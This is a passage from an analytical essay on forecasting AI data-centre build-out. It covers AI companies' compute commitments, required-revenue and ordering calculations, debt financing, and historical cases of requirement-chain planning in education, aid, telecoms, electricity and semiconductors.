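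Announced commitments keep changing. Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in* reports that OpenAI, which had spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments, was telling investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. By November the figure was about $750 billion, according to ETV Bharat. The totals may not cover the same years, but a forecast based on the first would have needed revising twice. Nvidia's much-publicised $100 billion for OpenAI was also less firm than it sounded. *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption* (Combs, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest "up to" that amount and that Nvidia would go one step at a time.

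A cancelled plan doesn't always mean less capacity. Gardizy reported in The Information that early in 2026 OpenAI declined to expand at Abilene, and that its partner Oracle lined up another customer for the expansion before dropping the plan. She did not think demand was cooling. By June, Epoch listed an Abilene expansion for Microsoft, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents due in November 2027. If this is the same expansion, somebody will build it after all, and a forecaster who had added up each company's announcements would have counted it two or three times.

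For these reasons, a forecaster should give very little weight to a request for power, more to a signed contract with penalties, and still more to equipment on site. Epoch's site data are useful partly because they draw on satellite images and permits as well as announcements.

### When a forecast creates its own orders

Forecasts also influence the orders that people later cite as evidence for them. Suppose an AI developer predicts that its systems will do a researcher's job in 2028 and plans its data centres accordingly. Chipmakers hear about the plan and raise their sales forecasts. An analyst uses those sales forecasts to estimate how much compute will exist in 2028, and finds enough to train the automated researcher. The developer can now cite the analysis as independent support for its prediction, although every number in it goes back to the developer.

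Parts of this loop are visible. Epoch's 2024 chip estimate used demand forecasts from TSMC and AMD, and Aschenbrenner cited AMD's forecast to support his own. Globes' *איך סם אלטמן רתם את עמק הסיליקון לחלום ה-AI שלו*, from late 2025, describes how quickly belief can raise company valuations. The shares of Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom jumped on four days in two months after the companies announced deals connected with OpenAI, adding $630 billion to their combined value. Some of these suppliers were also helping OpenAI pay for their chips. According to the article, Huang offered OpenAI a deal after watching Altman announce one with SoftBank, the Japanese investment company.

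Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that he wanted 250 gigawatts of capacity by 2033. To get there from 12 gigawatts in 2030, OpenAI would have to nearly triple its capacity every year for three years. Even a chipmaker that doubts the target may expand because it fears that a competitor believes it.

A loop like this can make an infrastructure forecast come true, because data centres still exist even if people built them for a mistaken reason. It can supply the compute to attempt the expected capability, but it can't otherwise make the capability forecast come true. If investors relied on a forecast, their investment isn't evidence for it.

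Some forecasters invest based on their own forecasts. Aschenbrenner runs a fund, named Situational Awareness after his essay, that bets on the build-out he predicted. Having money at stake suggests he believes what he writes, and it gives him an incentive to notice mistakes. It also gives him an interest in persuading others, because share prices rise when other investors come to agree with him, which can happen years before anyone knows whether he was right about AGI. Good returns would be evidence that he correctly judged either the spending or other investors.

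## Who pays: demand, revenue and financing

Investors will fund the chips, buildings and power in a requirement chain only if they expect to earn their money back. An automated researcher would probably find customers, but an investor in 2026 needs to know how many there will be, how much they will pay and how soon.

### How much revenue an investment needs

Suppose investors put up an amount I for equipment that lasts n years and want a yearly return r. They then need a fixed payment each year of

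payment = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This is the formula for a repayment mortgage. Adding running costs o gives the yearly cost of the computing. An AI developer also has to pay its staff and sales partners and make a profit, so computing can take up only a share c of its revenue. The revenue it needs is

required revenue = (payments + o) / c

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital cost of one gigawatt at $41 billion, of which $28 billion is computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and the other $13 billion of assets lasts twenty, the yearly payments at a 10% return are $7.4 billion and $1.5 billion. Electricity and upkeep add another $1.5 billion, bringing the yearly cost to $10.4 billion. If computing costs take 60% of revenue, the gigawatt must bring in $17.4 billion a year.

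| Change to the example | Required revenue per gigawatt, per year |
|---|---|
| None | $17.4 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $23.8 billion |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $14.6 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $19.9 billion |
| Computing takes 40% of revenue | $26.0 billion |
| Computing takes 80% of revenue | $13.0 billion |

The target return matters least here, and the share c can change very quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Compute spending therefore fell from 250% of revenue to 48%. It rose to about 59% in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and earned about $17 billion in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating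 Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

The same arithmetic works for the whole industry. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites roughly $750 billion in capital expenditure this year at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. If all of it went on AI, it would buy about 18 gigawatts and need about $320 billion of additional revenue a year, or $1.6 trillion over five years.

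The best-known calculation of this kind is much simpler. In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia started with Nvidia's expected sales rate of $150 billion a year. He doubled it to cover the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. This gave $600 billion in revenue, and he asked where it would come from. This year's $750 billion of investment already includes the buildings, so his method doubles it only once, to $1.5 trillion, which is close to the five-year total above. His result is best read as the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's chips. Comparing it with a single year's revenue exaggerates the shortfall, especially while investment is growing.

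Revenue has since grown much faster than Cahn's requirement. OpenAI's run rate rose from $2 billion in early 2024 to more than $25 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The two companies' revenue has therefore grown more than fortyfold, while the requirement has grown 2.5-fold. Their revenue is still less than a third of the $320 billion a year required for 2026's investment alone.

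In September 2025, the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for about $500 billion of investment a year, and would fall $800 billion short. The four companies passed that level of investment in 2026. At Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue for each dollar invested, their current spending would require $3 trillion of annual revenue.

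Anyone checking these totals against actual sales has to avoid counting the same money twice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from its customers. An analyst who counts those payments as demand for AI is partly counting money from OpenAI's investors.

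Analysts can also start from a share price. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. Revenue would have to grow only about 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year from the third quarter's pace to reach that range. But the shares began trading in November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, so buyers presumably expected considerably more.

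### Working out what investment would be worth it

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model that starts with the value of automation and works out how much spending it would justify, whereas required-revenue calculations start with the spending. In the model, an increase in effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. An imaginary "social planner" who controls the whole economy chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

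In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the planner's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and nearly 80 times what the four largest spenders planned that year. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and that full automation would capture much of it. Reaching full automation even a year earlier is worth trillions, so the planner invests heavily long before AI brings in much revenue.

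Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less. The result barely changed when they accounted for companies not capturing all the benefits of their own research. They then also had the planner believe there was a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, which cut first-year investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above the real level. They suggest other explanations, including future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and conformism, but say they can't identify the main one.

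They see the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, which they would weigh against the harm AI might do. But they consider the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

The gap is mostly evidence against the model as a guide to what investors will do. The model's planner collects every benefit of automation and cannot go bankrupt, whereas a company has to borrow, captures only part of the benefit, and may lose its customers to a competitor. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between AI companies, and with it prices and interest rates. Even the version with uncertainty assumes that full automation is possible. The planner may doubt this for a while, but never builds the data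 centres and then finds out that full automation is impossible. GATE can therefore show that a capability would be worth a huge investment if it is achievable, but not that anyone will make the investment.

### Ordering before demand is known

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it has to choose an amount before it knows how much customers will want. Retailers ordering newspapers or winter coats have the same problem, and economists have a standard solution to it.

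Suppose compute costs 60 of every 100 in revenue, and capacity that nobody buys is worthless. One more unit of capacity earns 40 if a customer turns up and loses 60 if none does. It is worth ordering as long as

(chance of selling it) × 40 > (chance of not selling it) × 60

The two sides are equal when the chance of selling the last unit is 60%, so the best order is the amount that demand has a 60% chance of exceeding, or the 40th percentile of forecast demand. If the median forecast is threefold growth and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, the best order is enough for about 2.5-fold growth.

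| Change to the example | Percentile to order | Growth to order for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40th | 2.5 times |
| Uncertainty is a factor of 3 | 40th | 2.3 times |
| The buyer can cover a shortfall by paying 50% extra | 33rd | 2.2 times |
| The buyer can rent out spare capacity at half its cost | 57th | 3.4 times |
| Compute costs 15 of every 100 | 85th | 6.2 times |

A buyer who follows this rule in the basic case will run short 60% of the time, so a shortage is not evidence that the order was a mistake. The order is below the median demand forecast even though the buyer expects demand to triple. The combined orders of many such buyers would therefore provide less infrastructure than their own demand forecasts imply.

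The last row matters because it isn't clear which ratio describes Anthropic. It spent about 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, including only 15% on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic considers only the cost of serving one more customer, it should order generously, especially since it can use unsold capacity for research. But if it has to keep up its research to keep its customers, that cost isn't optional, and the ratio of 60 fits better.

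The calculation also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. If a company with annual revenue of 100 spends 600 on orders for tenfold growth and its revenue only triples, it loses 300, or three years of its original revenue. A company that might not survive that loss should order less than the formula gives.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described his choice in similar terms. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes him saying in December 2025 that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". In February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors. Kim thinks Anthropic underestimated demand and will suffer for it. Kim may be right about the outcome, but under the model a company with thin margins should order below the median, and a risk of bankruptcy strengthens the case for caution.

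### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold. The New York Times, as relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter, reported that Amodei said this growth had greatly increased the need for computing power. Annualised rates can make the miss look larger than it was, since 80-fold a year is threefold a quarter and tenfold a year is 1.8-fold a quarter. Demand after three months was about 1.7 times the plan, which was still enough to leave customers without service.

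Outside forecasts were also too low. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated Anthropic's past growth of tenfold a year, but warned that this was an aggressive forecast and that growth had already slowed to sevenfold. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly expected slower growth than their trend lines implied. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 1.8 times what growth of tenfold a year would have produced by then.

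Anthropic's purchase commitments then rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts its commitments including leases at $895.4 billion, of which the company expects to incur $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. If computing takes $60 of every $100 in revenue, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $175 billion a year to support that spending, 2.6 times the third quarter's pace. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Anthropic can afford the commitments if that forecast is roughly right, but would have great difficulty paying for them if revenue stays at its current level.

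Much of this money is due whether or not customers appear. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments, and about 80% of that either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. However, Anthropic has an agreement with xAI for up to $84.5 billion of capacity, most of which it can cancel with 90 days' notice. This capacity is much safer to order, because Anthropic can drop what it doesn't need, leaving xAI to find another customer.

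In the short run, Anthropic may still have ordered too little. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the past rate Epoch AI found, it would spend about $100 billion in that time and have to buy the rest of the compute at short notice. In the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity this way, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

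OpenAI had bigger plans, even after scaling them back from an earlier figure of $1.4 trillion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 alone at about $50 billion, nearly four times the company's 2025 revenue. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that this spending was reducing demand for OpenAI's shares, while Anthropic had won credit for its discipline. But OpenAI was also telling investors that its extra compute was an advantage, and that argument became more convincing as Anthropic ran short of compute.

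The industry as a whole also seemed to be underestimating demand in spring 2026. Epoch AI estimated that customers might want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second at current prices, and that this demand was growing about tenfold a year. It expected the capacity to meet it to grow only 3.4-fold. If supply and demand started out equal, demand at the same prices would be nearly three times supply a year later.

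In practice, either prices rise until demand matches supply or companies ration. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, doubling prices would be enough to close the threefold gap. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic rationed by making subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged.

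Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate of tenfold growth is uncertain. It rests partly on Google's total token count, and nobody outside Google knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. Flat-rate subscriptions also encourage people to use tokens they wouldn't pay for individually, and demand that exists only at prices below cost is a poor reason to build a data centre.

### Borrowing against future revenue

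Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan. Lenders committed much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged, so this case is a test of whether they will lend against revenue that doesn't exist yet.

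About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A company created for this transaction borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of what is still owed on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, which runs AI data centres, rents these and supplies them to Anthropic. If Fluidstack defaults, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

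Repaying the chip debt in equal instalments over five years would take roughly $8 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the time of the announcement. Few lenders would have taken that risk without Broadcom's guarantee. Those it covered accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, while those it didn't cover, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5%. Over five years, paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% raises the yearly payment by less than 8%, so the guarantee mattered more for attracting lenders than for lowering the interest rate.

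Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of leading developers' compute in the near term. Broadcom guarantees Anthropic's leases, and it and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Lenders would need such a guarantee most if demand for AI collapsed, but that is also when it would be least reliable, because Broadcom would lose chip sales while having to pay for Anthropic's leases, and the repossessed chips would fetch little. In UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

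Investors grew more nervous about AI debt in the autumn. Anthropic warned in its filing that some of its contracted capacity might not arrive if its partners couldn't borrow enough to buy the chips. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion before the share sale. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes a wider loss of enthusiasm because of high capital spending and weaker demand.

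The terms Anthropic itself got don't seem to have tightened much, though. On 26 October it announced a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance more Broadcom equipment. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, or 68% of the total, compared with 84% in the earlier deal. If the $63 billion is mostly debt, the new lenders accepted more of the risk. Around the same time, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's junior debt seemed to be trading at about 8.5%, its original rate.

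Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports orders for nearly seven times the available shares, in a week when the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 4.4%. About $79 billion of the proceeds went to Anthropic. Together with the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines it had in September, that would pay for about half of its commitments through 2030 without any revenue. Smaller companies that build and rent out data centres have no such reserves, so tighter credit would probably delay their projects first.

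### A glut or a lasting shortage

MacCarthy accepts that data centres are scarce today but expects the industry to build more than customers will pay for. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that global demand for new data centre capacity will be 56 gigawatts in 2027, against a supply of 51, and 86 gigawatts in 2028, against a supply of 68. The 2028 shortage would disappear if demand were 21% below the forecast, and forecasts in this industry have missed by much more.

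If all 119 gigawatts completed in those two years served AI customers on the terms of the example above, they would also need about $2.1 trillion of revenue a year, more than ten times the revenue Anthropic forecasts for itself in 2028. Some of the capacity will support advertising, search and other businesses that don't charge for AI directly, but those businesses would still have to earn more because of it.

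Competition makes it harder to earn that money. An Observer article argues that several models can do most office work equally well, so customers will choose the cheapest. It also argues that many large companies still use AI only for basic tasks that older models can handle. Each developer may also be ordering capacity for customers that only one of them will win. Because many contracts require payment regardless of use, data centres will keep opening after demand slows.

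People who expect the shortage to last can point to what customers are paying now. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is largely sold out through 2027, and that prices for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. These companies have an interest in talking up demand, but contracts signed at higher prices are better evidence of it than executives' opinions.

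There is also a good argument that demand will keep growing. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it can afford to pay more for chips or charge customers less. Better models can do work that existing ones can't, and people may use AI more as it gets cheaper. Supply is harder to expand. Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centres, and MacCarthy cites a count of $260 billion in cancelled projects this year. Cancellations make a glut less likely, although some of those projects were probably duplicate requests that nobody meant to build.

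A shortage now could help cause a glut later. Suppose customers want 170 units of computing and only 100 exist. Buyers expect demand to triple within a year, so they order enough to bring capacity to 510. If demand only doubles, to 340, a third of the capacity will be idle, and the owners will still have to repay loans for all of it.

The rental price of old chips is one of the better early signs of the market's direction. CoreWeave's chief executive reportedly expects to earn more next year from Nvidia chips bought four years ago than in any year so far. If chips stay useful for seven years instead of five, the required revenue per gigawatt in the example falls by about 16%, and many investments that look doubtful become reasonable. In a glut, rents for old chips would probably fall first, because customers would move to newer chips that do the same work with less electricity. Owners would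 then have fewer years to recover their money, just as customers became able to demand lower prices.

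## How the same method did in other fields

Requirement chains from other fields are old enough to check against what happened. The table sets out five of them.

| Field | Target | Coefficient | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, 1960s | National output in 1975 | Skilled workers per unit of output | School and university places |
| Development aid, 1960s–1990s | GDP growth, often 7% a year | Investment per point of growth | Foreign aid |
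| Telecoms, late 1990s | Room for future internet traffic | Traffic doubling every 100 days | Fibre-optic networks |
| Electricity, 1960s–1970s | Economic growth | Energy per unit of output | Power plants, many of them nuclear |
| Semiconductors, from 1992 | Transistors per chip | Width of the smallest features | New manufacturing equipment |

Four of the five cases went badly, but they don't give the method's failure rate, because people remember expensive mistakes better than forecasts that worked.

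### Engineers per unit of output

The OECD's Mediterranean Regional Project planned education in Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia for 1960–75. Its planners started from targets for economic growth and worked back to the schooling the workforce would need. In simplified form, they calculated for each industry

graduates needed = output × (workers / output) × (share of workers in the occupation) × (share of the occupation needing the qualification)

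and then added up the industries.

Schools only have to supply the increase in this number and replace people who retire, so the number they must train is very sensitive to the ratios. Suppose a country wants output to grow 6% a year for 15 years. If output per worker grows 3% a year, the country needs 54% more engineers. If it grows 4% a year, the country needs only 33% more, which cuts the extra engineers by nearly two fifths.

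*An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994) cites two early evaluations of such forecasts, by Hollister in 1967 and by Ahamad and Blaug in 1973. They showed that it was hard to make projections accurate enough to match graduates to jobs, and that education, training and occupation were related in far more complicated ways than planners had assumed. For instance, an engineering graduate may become a manager, while a technician without a degree does an engineer's job. A planner could therefore predict the number of engineering jobs correctly and still be wrong about how many engineering degrees were needed.

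The fixed ratio of workers to output has a better record than this suggests. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient Manpower Requirements Model, 1960-1970*, Freeman (1980) found that it explained much of the change in employment among detailed occupations, although employers also responded to wages. The ratios stayed accurate because relative wages changed only moderately, while changes in the mix of industries shifted demand a great deal. A coefficient that fits the past well for this reason can fail when prices change more.

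The 1973 oil shock changed the French and West German economies so much that their occupational forecasts were wrong. France's planners stopped publishing comparisons of supply and demand by occupation in the plan for 1976–80, and left occupational projections out of the next plan altogether. Hughes (1993), in *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*, describes how forecasters lowered their ambitions in response, emphasising the medium term and offering their results as background for policy and career advice, no longer as a basis for deciding how many graduates to produce. By the early 1990s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was revising its projections every two years.

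### Investment per point of growth

Development economists used a chain with fewer links. Its main coefficient is the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR), the share of GDP that a country must invest for each percentage point of growth:

required investment = ICOR × target growth

aid needed = required investment − domestic saving − private finance

World Bank economists working on Uganda in 1996 used a growth target of 7% and an incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) of 3, which implies investment of 21% of GDP. If saving and private finance covered, say, 12% of GDP, donors would have to fill a "financing gap" of 9%.

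In *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, Easterly (1999) reports that over 90% of the World Bank's country economists used some version of this model, decades after academic economists had abandoned it. He tested both of its links. If the first held, each extra dollar of aid would add at least a dollar of investment. Of 88 countries with data for 1965–95, only six met this condition, and two of those, Hong Kong and China, had received hardly any aid. In 36 countries, investment was significantly lower when aid was higher.

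The second link implies that growth rises in proportion to the previous year's investment. Only four of 138 countries passed that test with an ICOR in the usual range of 2 to 5. Tunisia was the only country to pass both tests, and Easterly thinks one success among so many was probably chance.

Zambia had a high initial investment rate and received a lot of aid, so the model predicted it would become an industrialised country. Instead, investment fell as aid rose, and the investment that took place brought no short-run growth. Zambia remained one of the poorest countries.

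Easterly points out that these tests don't measure whether aid works, because a drought can reduce investment and attract aid at the same time. He accepts that investment and growth are related over the long run, but he objects to using a fixed ratio to work out how much aid a country needs over the next few years.

Defenders of the model replied that investment was necessary for growth, even if it wasn't sufficient. If so, the model could still have been used to work out how much investment a growth target required. But the data contradict this claim too, because most episodes in which a country grew by 7% or more in a year happened without the required investment. With an ICOR of 3.5, only 9% of these episodes followed the required investment, and with an ICOR of 2, only 37% did.

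An economist who recalculates the ICOR every year can always make the equation balance, so a failure like this is easy to miss. Easterly also suspects that aid agencies kept the model because it gave them a simple calculation to justify their spending. Recipient countries had a reason to like it too, because a country that saved less had a larger gap for donors to fill.

### Fibre for traffic that doubled every 100 days

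In April 1998, the US Commerce Department published an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. In *off-topic*, a mailing-list discussion of the period, the mathematician Odlyzko (2010) traces the figure through a paper by the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers. According to Odlyzko, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNet's. Yu (2010), in the same discussion, remembers the statement as describing UUNet's traffic over a limited period, and considers it unfair to assume that anyone meant to mislead the public. In both accounts, other people applied one company's figure to the whole internet.

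In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main US long-distance links had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but only about once a year since 1997. Some of his evidence was circumstantial because most carriers kept their statistics private, but simple arithmetic was enough to refute the popular claim that traffic kept doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would then have accounted for about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

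Executives kept using the claim. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it as proof that fibre supply could not possibly meet demand within a few years. Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* reports that more than a dozen companies built expensive networks based on this belief.

The internet was also still a small part of the networks these companies were expanding. The table shows how demand for US long-distance capacity would grow over four years at the growth rates of the time.

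| Use | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private company lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total would have grown about 2,500-fold.

Telecoms companies laid far less cable than that. The length of fibre in the ground grew about fivefold over those four years, only slightly faster than demand. But better optical equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much traffic, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. The forecast had been wrong at two steps, traffic growth and traffic per fibre. A planner who forecast traffic perfectly but assumed that each fibre's capacity would stay the same would have laid almost as much cable as the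 companies did, and ended up with about 100 times the capacity needed. Investors lost roughly $100 billion on American long-distance fibre.

Extra capacity didn't quickly create the missing traffic either. Odlyzko had detailed records for the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States. The link was badly congested when its operator tripled its capacity at the end of 1998, but traffic grew faster only briefly before returning to its usual growth rate. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew about 100-fold and traffic about 20-fold. Users liked the faster, emptier link, but a company that had borrowed to build it would have needed them to fill it.

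### Power plants for an economy that used less energy

American electricity planners in the 1960s and early 1970s used economic output to forecast total energy use, then estimated the share that would go into generating electricity, and finally the power plants needed. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares such forecasts with what happened. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo predicted that the United States would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, but it used 103. The energy researcher Chauncey Starr extrapolated electricity's share of energy use to 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. Multiplying the two forecasts gives about 100 exajoules for electricity generation, three times the actual amount.

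Most of the forecast error came from energy use per unit of output. Before the embargo, energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades. Afterwards, Americans used energy much more efficiently, and the correlation disappeared. Higher prices were only part of the reason. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Later researchers blamed the model's inability to represent how technology changes in response to economic conditions.

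Long lead times made the error expensive. Suppose a utility needs ten years to build a plant and expects demand to grow 7% a year, as it had for decades. It plans for almost twice its current demand. If demand grows only 2.5% a year, the utility needs just 28% more capacity, and about a third of the planned system is surplus. From the early 1970s onwards, utilities cancelled more than 100 of the nuclear reactors they had ordered, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped. A public consortium in Washington State started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

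Some forecasters also wanted to promote a technology. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 US Atomic Energy Commission forecast as designed to promote nuclear plants by arguing that electricity demand would keep growing.

A long-range forecast can look accurate partway through and still turn out wrong. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected American energy use to 2000. Demand exceeded the projection during the 1960s, then grew more slowly after the oil shocks, and in 1980 it almost equaled the projection. By 2000 the study's medium projection was 37% too high.

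Forecasters who looked at what people used electricity for could do better. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had an air conditioner, so the California Energy Commission reasoned that air conditioning would add little more to demand. It correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow. The commission's forecasts of peak demand from 1988 onwards were generally within 5% of the actual figure, but California still had repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001. A dry winter, many power plants shutting down at the same time and loopholes in the market rules all contributed.

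In May 1999, during the internet boom, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They got much of their estimate by multiplying numbers of devices by watts per device, assuming about 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its accessories. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared these assumptions with data on real equipment and found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In 2010, data centres used about 2% of US electricity.

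Watts per device should have been the most reliable link in that chain, since anyone with a power meter could have checked it.

### The chip industry's roadmap

Chipmakers used requirement chains for more than twenty years with much better results. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought manufacturers, equipment suppliers and researchers together to write a national roadmap, which became international in the late 1990s. They began with a target density for each future generation of chips. Fitting twice as many transistors on the same chip means shrinking every feature to about 0.7 of its old width, so that it takes up half the area. From the target density they derived how fine a pattern the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) would have to draw, how precisely successive layers would have to line up, and when the equipment had to be ready. They looked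 about 15 years ahead and marked in red any requirement nobody knew how to meet.

A new lithography machine can't be used without suitable light sources, masks and light-sensitive coatings, which different companies make. The roadmap gave these companies a common date to aim for. Transistor density kept doubling, often ahead of schedule. The 1994 edition forecast 180-nanometre features for 2001, and manufacturers reached them in 1999. It is hard to tell how much of this the roadmap caused, because chipmakers were also competing with one another.

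The biggest difference from the failures is probably that the companies choosing the target were also going to buy the equipment. A supplier still took a risk, but it didn't have to infer from a transistor count that somebody would want its machine. Most of the chain's coefficients were also physical quantities that engineers could measure in existing factories. And because the roadmap was revised every year or two, errors could be corrected before they had compounded for fifteen years.

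The roadmap also failed where these conditions didn't hold. It called for a move to larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers in the early 2010s. Equipment makers would have had to spend billions of dollars developing new machines for a handful of customers who wouldn't commit to buying enough of them, and the wafers never reached mass production. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but they produced too much heat at such speeds, and most stayed below 4 gigahertz.

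The roadmap also specified what kind of equipment the industry would need, but each company decided how many factories to build. The industry was no better than others at making that decision. Chip companies expanded heavily during the internet boom, and in 2001 world chip sales fell by about a third. Suppliers to AI developers can use the method in the same limited way. Once Nvidia has settled the design of its next system, makers of memory, cooling and power equipment can work out what each rack requires, but they can't work out from the design how many racks customers will buy in 2030.

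### How AI infrastructure compares

AI forecasters have less reason than the education planners to trust a fixed ratio. Freeman's ratios held because relative wages moved only moderately, while the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Developers also have more ways to substitute one input for another. For example, they can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which changes how many chips they need and what they use them for.

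Both links of the aid model look stronger in AI. Developers who borrow money for chips generally do buy them, because the loan contract requires it. The link from compute to prediction error has held over many orders of magnitude, which is far better evidence than anyone had for a constant ICOR. But a capability may still not require the amount of compute that a forecaster derives for it. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 and very likely took less training compute. Researchers also calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so a forecaster who re-estimates it every year can make the numbers add up as easily as an economist can with a new ICOR.

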